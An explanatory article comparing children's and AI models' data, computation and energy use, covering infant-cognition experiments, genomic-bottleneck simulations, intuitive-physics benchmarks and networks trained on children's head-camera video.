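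Software then estimated what the infant could hear. It divided the recordings into one-minute clips, searched them for speech, and used an image model to judge which room the infant was probably in. It then transcribed the strongest sound recording from that room. People checked random minutes and found that 76 per cent of the clips where the software had detected both the infant and speech did contain both. The software had detected 90 per cent of all the clips that contained both. Its transcripts differed from human ones in about half the words, and two human transcribers disagreed almost as much, since household speech is often faint or comes from another room. The software's word counts were more reliable than its wording, with a correlation of 0.84 with human counts.

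*The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) reports transcripts of roughly 6 to 27 million words each for eight of the children, from 3 to 7.5 hours of speech a day. An "hour of speech" means sixty one-minute clips in which somebody spoke, so multiplying the hours by the speed of conversation would give far too many words.

The totals allow a rough estimate of words per day. No child's recordings covered more than 990 days, so the largest total implies at least 27,000 words a day. The shortest set of recordings covered 495 days, so the smallest total implies at most 12,000. At those rates, a child would hear 9 to 20 million words by age two and 44 to 100 million by age ten. These estimates could be too low because the cameras missed outings and nursery, or too high because the microphones picked up background talk that an infant may have ignored.

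Word frequencies also vary between homes. Raviv and colleagues compared them across the eight homes and a widely used archive of children's conversations. For about half the words, at most four of these nine collections had similar frequencies, even when a twofold difference counted as similar. A child learns from one family's talk, which a few hours of recording represent poorly.

### How large is the language gap?

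Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word. The companies behind the strongest models generally don't publish how many tokens they train them on, but Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3, a family of models it released in April 2025. At the English rate, that is about 27 trillion words. The table divides this total by the number of words a child hears, using the Denver average and the high rate from the Princeton homes.

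| Child's age | Words heard per day | Total words heard | Qwen3's words for each word the child heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13,000 | 9.5 million | 2.8 million |
| 2 | 27,000 | 20 million | 1.4 million |
| 10 | 13,000 | 47 million | 570,000 |
| 10 | 27,000 | 99 million | 270,000 |

These ratios are larger than Frank's mainly because developers have kept adding training text. A child who heard 13,000 words a day would hear about 440 billion words in 92,000 years, roughly as much text as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. At that rate, hearing as many words as Qwen3 processed would take 5.7 million years.

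But Qwen3 also learned far more than a child does. Its training text covered 119 languages and dialects, along with programming and a great deal of science. Comparing a child and a model after the same amount of language is a better test of data efficiency than the ratio of their totals. In August 2026, Frank told *MIT Technology Review* that toddlers start to produce intelligible sentences after hearing around 10 to 30 million words, but that training GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 30 million words gives "a nonsense generator" (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). GPT-2 is an old model, though, and a different design or training method might get more from the same words.

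The gap also matters because the supply of text is limited. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Qwen3's training text was equivalent to 12 per cent of that stock.

### Does a child see more than a language model reads?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, one of Dupoux's co-authors, argues that counting words misses most of a child's data. He starts from 16,000 waking hours in the first four years. The two optic nerves, which carry signals from the eyes to the brain, have about two million fibres between them. If each fibre carries one byte (eight bits) a second, the total is

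$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s} \times 2{,}000{,}000\ \text{bytes/s} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

At LeCun's figure of three bytes per token, Qwen3's training text comes to about $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ bytes. That is about as much data as a four-year-old has taken in through vision, and an older child has taken in more.

The waking hours are the most reliable part of this calculation, which puts them at eleven a day. Cusack and colleagues assume ten. Science News' *How do babies learn words?* describes an experiment that used about 60 hours of video from one boy's head camera, roughly 1 per cent of his waking hours. That implies 6,000 waking hours over the 19 months he wore it, or about ten a day. At ten hours a day, a child has been awake for 7,300 hours by age two. LeCun's figure for the first four years, plus 13 hours a day after that, gives about 44,000 hours by age ten.

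| Age | Waking hours | Visual data at 2 million bytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,300 | $5 \times 10^{13}$ bytes |
| 4 | 16,000 | $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ bytes |
| 10 | 44,000 | $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ bytes |

The rate per fibre is less certain. In an earlier version, LeCun assumed ten bytes a second per fibre and a smaller training text, and estimated that the child received about fifty times as much data as the text contained. The lower rate fits the evidence better. In 2006 Kristin Koch and her colleagues measured signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends about ten million bits a second, or a little over one byte per fibre.

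The main objection is that most of this data is redundant. A baby who stares at a wall for a minute takes in 120 million bytes by this count, enough to store about 20 million written words, but learns very little from them. LeCun replies that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, because a network can predict one part of its input from another only if the two are related. He's right, but redundancy also weakens the comparison with text. A byte of video usually repeats much more of what came before than a byte of text does, so equal numbers of bytes don't provide equal amounts to learn from.

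Counting objects gives a very different result. Cusack and colleagues assume that a baby sees a new object every ten seconds for ten hours a day. That is 3,600 objects a day and 1.3 million a year, about the number of images in the standard version of ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train AlexNet in 2012. In 2024, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour reflects only about ten bits of information a second. At that rate, four years of waking life come to about 72 million bytes, an even smaller figure. But people presumably learn things that never show in their behaviour, so this is better treated as a low extreme than as an estimate of what a child learns from.

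### Computation and energy

Computation can be compared without deciding whether a word is worth more than a picture. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the computation in a human lifetime as one guide to when AI might transform the economy. She drew on work by Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated how many basic arithmetic operations a computer would need to match the brain. Between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ signals cross the brain's synapses each second. If reproducing the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 operations, the brain does the equivalent of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second, with $10^{15}$ as a central figure. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so

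$$10^{15}\ \text{operations/s} \times 10^{9}\ \text{s} = 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

Researchers commonly estimate the number of operations used to train a language model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Epoch AI estimated about $5 \times 10^{26}$ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Some training runs since then have probably been larger, but developers rarely publish the figures.

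| Assumed brain rate (operations a second) | Brain total to age 32 | Llama 3.1 as a multiple | Grok 4 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $10^{22}$ | 3,800 | 50,000 |
| $10^{15}$ | $10^{24}$ | 38 | 500 |
| $10^{17}$ | $10^{26}$ | 0.4 | 5 |

The estimates span a factor of ten thousand, and at the top of the range an adult brain has done more computation than Llama 3.1's training required. Counting only the first two years of life lowers the central estimate for the brain to $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and counting the first ten lowers it to $3 \times 10^{23}$. Cotra gave the lifetime estimate only 5 per cent of the weight among her methods. AI developers passed $10^{24}$ operations in 2022 without producing a machine with an adult's range of abilities, so matching the brain's computation was not enough with the methods of the time.

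The computation gap is much smaller than the language gap, which suggests that children do more processing for each word they hear. By age ten, a child's brain has performed about $7 \times 10^{15}$ operations per word heard, according to the central estimate. Llama 3.1's training used about $3 \times 10^{12}$ per word, roughly two thousand times fewer. Most of the brain's operations go into seeing, moving and other functions, so the child's figure is an upper limit on the computation the brain uses for language. Still, children may need less data partly because they use more computation on each piece.

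A child uses far less energy than a large language model does in training. Meta reported using 30.8 million hours of chip time to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, on chips that draw up to 700 watts. The chips therefore used at most 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling or other equipment. That is nearly 70,000 times what a baby consumes in its first year, which Cusack and colleagues estimate at a little over 300 kilowatt-hours.

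The ratio falls over ten years. A child who eats an average of 1,400 kilocalories a day after its first birthday will have consumed about 5,700 kilowatt-hours by age ten, and training the model took about 3,800 times as much energy. If we count only the brain's share, 40 per cent of the total, the ratio rises to nearly 10,000. But every child has to learn for itself, while a company can train a model once and then copy it for millions of users.

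### Senses, replay and evolution

The same experience can take up thousands of times more data depending on how researchers store it. The Princeton microphones took 16,000 samples a second. At two bytes a sample, an hour of sound takes up 115 million bytes. A transcript of that hour takes up about 24,000 bytes, assuming the roughly 4,000 words typical of the more talkative homes. Unlike the transcript, the audio includes tone of voice and who is speaking, which can help a child learn, as well as a lot of background noise, such as the sound of dishes.

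Other senses add more data, but they can't fully explain why children need so few words. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk, often with only modest delays, although they receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation. Touch, hearing and conversation may give them much of what other children get from sight.

Counts of unique data also leave out repetition. Engineers often train a network on the same images dozens of times. For text, Niklas Muennighoff and his colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes through the same data worked nearly as well as fresh data, and that further passes helped less and less. Raviv and colleagues compare ordinary repeated passes to a child repeatedly reliving its first three years in random order. Their own model, which learns from the home recordings, instead replays some earlier speech at the end of each training day, mostly from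 recent days, as the brain is thought to do in sleep.

Through replay, a child's brain can process a word more times than the child hears it. Nobody knows how often the brain replays a given experience, so any count of words processed would be a guess. Cotra's estimate avoids this problem because it includes every second of life, asleep or awake.

Including evolution would reverse the comparison. Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors performed about $10^{41}$ operations, some 200 trillion times the estimate for Grok 4. Counting all of that as part of the child's learning seems excessive, since most of it went into keeping animals alive and only changes to the genome could pass to the next generation. The figures for AI models have a smaller omission of the same kind, because they cover the final training run but not the failed experiments before it. Language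 models also inherit a great deal from people, through text that records what earlier generations worked out. A newborn cannot read, so its inheritance depends largely on how much useful structure the genome can build into a brain.

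## What does an infant know before it learns?

Psychologists disagree about how much knowledge evolution has built into a newborn's brain. Some think babies start with basic expectations about objects and people, and others think babies quickly learn these from experience.

### A screen and a hidden box

The main test of what babies expect, called violation of expectation, compares how long a baby looks at a possible event and at a closely matched impossible one. In Renée Baillargeon's classic 1987 study, babies aged three and a half or four and a half months watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until their interest faded. An experimenter then stood a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen swung up, hid the box, and stopped against it after 112 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as though the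 box had disappeared.

The older babies looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had just grown bored with the full swing. The younger babies who had lost interest quickly at the start did the same. Without a box, babies showed no such preference. Baillargeon concluded that the babies knew the hidden box still existed and that a solid screen could not pass through it.

Other psychologists suspected a simpler cause. In 1999 Susan Rivera and her colleagues left out the first stage and found that five-and-a-half-month-old babies looked longer at the full swing whether or not a box was in the way, perhaps because the full swing involves more movement. One looking experiment rarely settles such a dispute, so the case for early knowledge depends on the combined results of many.

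### Six systems of core knowledge

The best-known theory built on these experiments comes from the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Her *Précis of What Babies Know* (2023) proposes six systems of core knowledge, for objects, places, number, shapes, agents and social partners. These systems emerge early in infancy, work automatically and unconsciously, and guide learning throughout life. In her account, they lie between perception and explicit belief.

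Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, describes this knowledge as abstract but not rich. The object system, for instance, doesn't distinguish a toy duck from a shoe. She also argues that studies of babies' reaching support the same conclusions about objects as studies of their looking times.

In her reply, she also corrects her definition of innateness. A system is innate if it is present and working at the infant's first effective "informational" encounters with the things it applies to, and learned if informational encounters shape it. The earlier version said "perceptual" instead of "informational". The change allows for children learning about something from a description or from television, and for innate knowledge of things a baby has already seen without getting any usable information from them.

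A system that starts working at four months could therefore still be innate, if it does so without first having to learn about its subject. Researchers can test this in animals raised without any view of objects. But the word "effective" leaves room for argument, because if an animal fails at first, a defender of the theory can say that its early encounters were not effective.

### Which findings have held up?

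The largest test of a famous claim about babies' moral sense did not support it. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes as it tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up the hill and another pushed it down. Given a choice between these two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

ManyBabies, a network that repeats infant experiments on a large scale, reran the test in 37 laboratories. Kelsey Lucca and her colleagues reported results from 567 babies aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Of those who saw the climber, 49.3 per cent chose the helper. In a comparison where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.9 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

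Spelke already doubted that babies have an inborn moral sense. Pushing a climber uphill is kind if the aim is to help, but not if the aim is to get the climber out of the way. She thinks that because core systems build on perception, they cannot easily distinguish these aims. Babies might also prefer a character simply because it is effective. The failed replication therefore does little to weaken her theory, but it is a reason for caution about other findings from similarly small samples.

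Some effects have held up in later tests, though they are modest. In 1992 Wynn reported that five-month-olds who saw one doll added to another looked longer when only one seemed to remain. Joan Christodoulou, Andrew Lac and David Moore pooled tests of this kind in 2017, covering 550 babies, and found that babies reliably looked longer at wrong results than at correct ones, by about a third of a standard deviation.

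Moore is also one of Spelke's main critics. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, call her book a "masterful compendium" of the evidence. But they object that it treats core knowledge as simply the product of evolution, and so does not explain how the systems develop in an individual baby, starting from a fertilised egg.

Spelke's reply mainly concerns standards of proof. Moore and Lewkowicz define learning as any functional change that results from experience, and she objects that this would include a concussion that changes how someone thinks. They would also treat all stimulation as potentially crucial until an experiment rules it out, but she points out that no experiment can remove all stimulation, since every live animal has at least a beating heart. These points are reasonable, but they don't supply the missing mechanism. The closest she comes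 to one is a hunch that the core systems internally generate the most important experiences before birth.

### Why the genome must store rules

Any mechanism has to work with the limited information in DNA. The human genome has about three billion chemical letters. With four possible letters, each carries two bits, so the genome can hold about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares this capacity with the space needed for a complete list of the brain's connections. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least a thousand synapses each, which makes $10^{14}$ synapses. To specify which of the $10^{11}$ neurons a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits, so the list would need

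$$10^{14} \times \log_2 10^{11} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

A list of every connection in the brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, even if every letter of the genome described wiring and the list left out the strength of each connection. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so its genome has room to list every connection between them. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate that a full table of the worm's possible connections takes up about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold 200 million. The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, so it has to store rules for wiring instead. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size, and a rule that uses chemical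 labels on cells can produce more complicated patterns.

Inherited rules can lead to quite specific behaviour. Some species of deer mice dig longer and more complex burrows than others, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Rules can also prepare an animal to learn. Rat pups form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, but its contents depend on the place.

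Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, simulated the bottleneck with two artificial networks, a large one representing the brain and a small one representing the genome. Each neuron in the brain network has a label made of binary digits. The genome network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair builds the whole brain network.

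The brain network then practises a task for several steps. The genome network learns to reproduce the improved connection strengths as closely as it can, and builds the next brain network from them. Over many rounds, this process looks for a genome $G$ that makes the following quantity small:

$$J = E_0(G) + \gamma H(G)$$

Here $E_0(G)$ is the brain network's error before it has any training of its own, $H(G)$ measures the size of the genome, and $\gamma$ sets how much size matters.

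A network built from a genome 322 times smaller than itself classified handwritten digits with 94 per cent accuracy before any training. A network that started from random connections reached about 98 per cent after full training. A genome 92 times smaller than its network gave 76 per cent accuracy on colour photographs in ten categories, compared with 89 per cent after full training. These experiments show that compact rules can encode a specific ability, although the human genome would have to compress the brain's wiring far more.

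The inherited start gave the network a higher initial score, but from there it improved at the same rate as a network that had reached that score from a random start. The benefits for new tasks were mixed. A genome developed on digits slightly slowed learning about pictures of clothes. When a network moved from photographs to house numbers, passing its first two layers through the genome worked better than copying them directly, but passing on its last two layers made learning worse.

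### Is evolution the infant's pre-training?

Children may learn from little data because evolution has already done the equivalent of pre-training. Zador supports part of this idea, arguing that training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and childhood learning, so "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning".

But evolution is a poor match for pre-training as engineers practise it, because the genome can pass on so little. Evolution may have involved $10^{41}$ operations, as Cotra estimated, but DNA can pass on at most 750 megabytes of the results. Engineers normally pass on most or all of a network's parameters. At two bytes each, the 405 billion parameters of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much.

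Evolution therefore resembles designing a network and its learning rules more than training it. Evolution may also supply some specific abilities, as the digit experiment suggests, but a baby's own growth and activity must still set most of its synapses. This is compatible with something like the pre-training that Cusack and colleagues place in the first year.

Zador suggests that the genome's small size may even be useful, because rules compact enough to be encoded in it are likely to be general. Spelke also expects inherited knowledge to be general, but because an ancient system has to serve many descendant species in different environments. Such a system is more likely to represent plants than coconuts.

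### Chicks and networks in the same chamber

Researchers can't raise a human baby without objects to find out what it knows when it first sees one, but they can do this with chicks, which can walk on the day they hatch. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared artificial networks with 35 chicks from an earlier experiment by Justin Wood, a member of the team.

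Wood hatched the chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first object they see, much as they would to a hen. In the second week, the screens showed this object beside an unfamiliar one, from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. The chicks recognised their own object from the new viewpoints too, even when the unfamiliar object's image was more similar to what they had seen before.

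The researchers then rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and recorded what a virtual agent saw as it moved around. They trained networks only on these images, 10,000 for each version of the chamber, using five methods of self-supervised learning. A simple classifier used each network's features to tell the two objects apart from viewpoints that the classifier had not trained on. The five methods' average scores ranged from 68.5 to 82.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A network can therefore learn useful features from seeing a single object.

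Untrained networks with random connection strengths also did better than chance. A 10-layer network scored 60.1 per cent and a 34-layer one 76.1 per cent. Their design already suits images because it applies the same local pattern detectors across the whole picture. The best training method added 28.8 points to the 10-layer network's score but only 4.2 to the 34-layer one's. Built-in structure and learning can partly replace each other, so we can't tell from an animal's success on a task how much of each it used.

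The comparison is not quite fair to the chicks. The classifier learned from labelled images of both objects, while the chicks had no labels and first saw the second object in the test. But the networks still beat chance when the classifier trained on just one range of viewpoints.

Other chick studies that Pandey and colleagues review are harder to reconcile with innate knowledge. Chicks develop object permanence, the ability to remember objects that have moved out of view, only after seeing objects move slowly and smoothly. Spelke could call this ability innate only if objects that move quickly or jerkily don't provide effective encounters.

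### Babies and machines watch the same cartoons

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark tests expectations about agents, using silent cartoons in which simple shapes move around a grid. In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues collected 288 responses from 11-month-olds across the benchmark's six tasks.

In one task, babies watched a shape repeatedly take an efficient path around obstacles to reach an object. They then looked longer when it took an unnecessarily long path. Babies who saw this task before a related one about inefficient agents looked for an average of 11.5 seconds at the long path and 7.9 seconds at the efficient one. After seeing a shape always approach the same object, babies also looked longer when it went to a different object than when it went to the usual one in a new place. This suggests that they expected the shape to want the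 object rather than the location.

The other four tasks produced no statistically significant difference. In one of them, babies tended to look longer at the outcome the designers had expected to be less surprising. Across all six tasks, babies did not look reliably longer at the outcomes meant to be surprising. The results suggest that infants have expectations about agents' goals and efficiency, but they do not support Stojnic and colleagues' stronger claim that infants have a "comprehensive understanding" of agents.

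Three specialised neural networks, trained only on thousands of similar cartoons from the benchmark, failed to reproduce even these two expectations. Their prediction errors were larger when the shape went to a new place than when it chose a new object, whereas the babies were more surprised by the new object. Because the networks' training was so narrow, the result is a poor guide to what larger systems with broader experience could do.

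### Can machines learn physics from video?

Researchers have also used violation of expectation to ask whether a machine needs built-in knowledge of objects. In 2022 Luis Piloto and his colleagues presented PLATO, a network whose design represents a scene as a set of separate objects. Hespos, in *Researchers trained an AI model to ‘think’ like a baby*, recounts that it predicted events better than a network without this structure and learned from the equivalent of 28 hours of video. This showed that a starting assumption can improve data efficiency. It did not explain where a baby would get that assumption, because the researchers had supplied it. (The Zero-shot World Model of Aw and colleagues also has built-in structure, which separates how things look from how they move.)

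V-JEPA, a network from Meta, has no built-in objects. It trains on ordinary videos with parts hidden, and predicts an abstract representation of the missing parts rather than their pixels. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, measured its surprise as the distance between the representation it predicted, $\hat{z}_t$, and the one it calculated from what happened next, $z_t$:

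$$\text{surprise}_t = \lVert \hat{z}_t - z_t \rVert_1$$

Each test paired a possible video with an impossible one, and V-JEPA was correct when its prediction error was higher for the impossible video. It scored 98 per cent on IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a network can understand intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge.

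The highest of these scores now looks unreliable. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) warns that models can partly solve many video tests from superficial cues. Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, found such a cue in IntPhys. Its designers had made impossible clips by joining two possible ones, so that, for example, one object became two behind a screen. Each original clip had its own faint visual noise, so the noise changed at the join. A simple detector that looked only for this change picked the impossible clip 99.8 per cent of the time.

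The researchers repaired the test by making the noise continuous. Emmanuel Dupoux worked on the original test, the 2025 study and this correction.

| Test | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys, original | V-JEPA | 98% |
| IntPhys, original | Noise detector | 99.8% |
| IntPhys, repaired | V-JEPA 2, three sizes | 58% to 69% |
| IntPhys 2 | V-JEPA 2, three sizes | 52% to 54% |
| IntPhys 2 | Gemini-4 Argon | 74.6% |
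| IntPhys 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% |
| IntPhys 2 | People | 96% |

IntPhys 2 is a newer test with more realistic scenes and moving cameras. The two frontier models in the table had to judge each video without a matching one to compare it with, which is harder. In 2025, models of this general kind performed close to chance on the older tests. Their progress since then shows that a system can learn a good deal of intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge of objects, but these models train on far more data than any infant receives.

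A network may also have information that its surprise score doesn't reveal. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal features of several video models and got roughly 55 to 68 per cent on IntPhys 2. That is better than the results from V-JEPA 2's surprise scores, but the classifiers were trained on the task, unlike babies in looking experiments.

Current models have more trouble when they must combine sight and sound. In a task by Villar-Corrales and colleagues, one cup hides a ball, and different sounds stand for different movements of the cups. The viewer must use the sounds to work out where the ball ends up. People scored 84 per cent, while Gemini-4 Argon scored 51 and no model beat chance. Gemini-4 Argon did better on easier tasks where it could match or count individual sounds without tracking their order.

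Training on a child's view of the world has not solved the problem so far. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of egocentric video from three children, and it scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, used recordings from the larger collection that Aw and colleagues used, and got scores near 50 per cent on the test designed for PLATO.

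Xu and Cai also checked whether the network's surprise occurred at the place and time of the impossible event. Early in training, surprise measured at that place and time and surprise averaged over the whole scene gave different answers for 28.7 per cent of video pairs. A network can therefore give the right answer because of something irrelevant in the background, just as a baby may look longer at an impossible event for reasons unrelated to its impossibility.

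These failures don't show that children need inborn physics, because the recordings cover only a small part of what children see and leave out the children's own actions. Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics partly by relating their movements to the changes they see.

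## Can a machine learn to see from a child's own video?

V-JEPA learned almost no intuitive physics from children's head cameras, but seeing also involves simpler skills, such as working out which parts of a scene are moving, how far away things are, and where one object ends and the next begins. For several years, researchers have trained networks on video filmed from children's point of view to find out how well they can learn these skills. These networks generally did much worse than ones trained on curated photographs. In 2026 a new design, the Zero-shot World Model, did far better on some of the skills.

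### What the head cameras recorded

Most of the research uses two collections of video. The older is SAYCam, which follows three children. They wore a camera for about two hours a week, starting when they were six to eight months old (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, *SAYCam*, 2021). Two continued until they were about two and a half. The third stopped at 24 months, when the pandemic began and a sibling arrived. Researchers usually train on about 472 hours of this video.

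All three mothers were psychologists, and none of the children had a sibling during the recordings. One child was filmed mostly between seven and ten in the morning. The picture quality is also poor. Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *The BabyView dataset*, note that the SAYCam camera blurred easily, printed the time on every frame, and often missed what the children were doing with their hands.

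Their own collection, BabyView, has 868 hours of sharper video from 31 families, nearly all in the United States, with children aged from five months to three years. (Aw and colleagues count 34 children.) The camera sits on a safety helmet and covers 100 degrees from top to bottom, so it can show an adult's face and a toy in the child's hands at once. It also records how the head moves. In 24 of the families, at least one parent has a graduate degree. Parents choose when to record and can withdraw any part for six months afterwards. The collection leaves out private moments such as baths.

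A head camera shows roughly where a child is looking. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites eye-tracking studies in which 80 per cent of children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the picture, though that area can contain several objects. Neither collection records what the child touches or how hard they push.

### Early results, and the gap that remained

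In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained networks without labels on video from the SAYCam children, using each child's video separately and all of it together. The networks had general-purpose designs with no built-in notion of objects. Orhan and Lake then froze each network and tested its features on nine tasks, such as naming objects, recognising places and marking outlines. For most tasks, they trained one extra layer on labelled pictures. The table gives average scores as a percentage of what the same design achieved after training on all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs.

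| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100 |
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 74.5 |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2 |
| One child, 194 hours | 69.7 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| 200 hours from adults' head cameras | 65.6 |
| None | 18.6 |

The network learned a good deal from one child's video, and adding video from two more children made almost no difference. But everyday video is repetitive, so one child's 194 hours, about 3.5 million frames at five frames a second, trained the network only about as well as 128,000 photographs.

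The networks trained on children's video were also more easily influenced by the background. When Orhan and Lake trained another kind of network to complete half-hidden pictures, it got colours and rough outlines right but failed at details such as a dog's legs. They suggested that children may not need an inborn ability to pick out objects, but left open whether networks with such general designs could reach a human level. The SAYCam videos total only about 40 days of a child's visual experience.

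More and better video did not solve the problem. Long and colleagues used a stronger self-supervised method, DINOv2, and tested how often a simple classifier could use its features to name the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The classifier was right 77.6 per cent of the time when DINOv2 was trained on ImageNet's own pictures, and 52.5 per cent when it was trained on SAYCam. Adding 430 hours of BabyView video raised the SAYCam result to 53.3 per cent, and doubling the BabyView video did not change it. Training on thousands of hours of video from adults' head cameras gave only 54.4 per cent, so the difficulty seems to lie in everyday video generally.

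Long and colleagues estimated that the method would need more than ten million hours of such video to match people, which is over 2,700 years at ten waking hours a day. The estimate is very rough because it extends the trend by a factor of several thousand. ImageNet is also an odd test for a model of a toddler, since a toddler couldn't name most of its categories. Still, the method clearly learned much less from a child's video than a child learns from seeing.

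### Predicting a frame from a few patches

Aw and colleagues changed what the network has to predict. The Zero-shot World Model is a world model, meaning a learned predictor of how a scene will change, including in response to an action. It trains on pairs of video frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart, each divided into 1,024 square patches. The network receives the whole first frame, $f_1$, and a random 10 per cent of the patches of the second, $f_2^{\text{masked}}$. From these it predicts the whole second frame, $\hat f_2$, and training makes the average squared error in the pixels as small as possible:

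$$\hat f_2 = \Psi_\Theta\big(f_1, f_2^{\text{masked}}\big), \qquad \min_\Theta \; \big\langle \lVert f_2 - \hat f_2 \rVert^2 \big\rangle$$

Here $\Psi$ is the network, $\Theta$ its parameters, and the angle brackets mean an average over all the pairs.

Suppose a red cup slides across a table. The first frame shows what the cup looks like but not where it will go. A revealed patch of the second frame may contain a piece of the handle in its new position, which shows how far the cup has moved. To predict the second frame well, the network must combine the cup's appearance in the first frame with the motion shown by the patches. Nobody has to label the cup or its movement for this to work. If patches of the background have shifted too, the camera has probably moved.

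A few patches carry most of the information about motion. Aw and colleagues measured the error only on a fifth of the second frame's patches, which they never revealed. Revealing 1 per cent of the frame cut this error by 65 per cent, and revealing 10 per cent cut it by about 90 per cent.

The model comes in two versions, with 170 million and one billion parameters. Training the smaller one took about 352 hours of chip time, and each chip draws up to 700 watts. That comes to at most 250 kilowatt-hours, slightly less energy than a baby consumes in its first year.

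### Finding an object by nudging it

After training, the network can only fill in frames. To get anything else out of it, the researchers use a procedure with three steps, which they call perturb, compare and aggregate. With a still photograph of a cup on a table, it works like this:

1. **Perturb.** Take one patch of the cup and place it 30 pixels to the right in an otherwise hidden second frame. Reveal the corners of the picture in their original places, which indicates that the camera is still.
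2. **Compare.** Let the network fill in the second frame. In its training videos, the parts of an object usually moved together, so it predicts the whole cup further to the right and the table where it was. Then measure how far each pixel has moved between the photograph and the prediction.
3. **Aggregate.** Count every pixel that moved more than a set distance as part of the cup. Repeat with nudges in eight directions and combine the answers into one outline.

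Measuring how far a point moves between two frames, which engineers call optical flow, uses the same three steps. The researchers add a small white dot to the first frame at position $x$, run the network with and without the dot, and subtract one prediction from the other. The difference $\Delta$ is largest where the dot has ended up, so

$$\text{flow}(x) = \arg\max |\Delta| - x$$

The researchers then derive depth from flow by using two pictures taken at the same moment from different positions, like the views from two eyes, as the first and second frames. Nearby points shift more between the views, and a point twice as far away shifts half as much. To test intuitive physics, they show the network where a hand has moved and check whether it predicts that the right objects move too. The network performs all these tasks zero-shot.

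### How well does it see?

The table compares networks trained on the 868 hours of BabyView with the same networks trained on about 7,000 hours of much more varied video. In each pair of scores, the smaller network's score comes first.

| Test | Child video | Varied video | A specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical flow: points located accurately | 61.6%, 65.0% | 71.3%, 74.0% | 62.5% (DPFlow) |
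| Depth: farther of two points chosen | 94.2%, 89.3% | 98.1%, 96.1% | 100% (FoundationStereo) |
| Outlines: overlap with the true outline, 0 to 1 | 0.496, 0.500 | 0.522, 0.610 | 0.622 (SAM2) |
| Physics: prediction closer to the outcome than to the start | 94%, 95% | 98%, 100% | None available |

These are strong results for networks that never trained on the tasks, but some of the comparisons favour them. For flow, every system received just two frames. CoTracker3, a tracker designed for whole videos, scored 58.0 per cent on two frames and 74.5 per cent on whole videos. For depth, Aw and colleagues report that their network beat several systems that judge distance from one picture, but their network used two. The main depth test also has only 103 pairs of points, so the smaller network's lead over the larger one is only five pairs.

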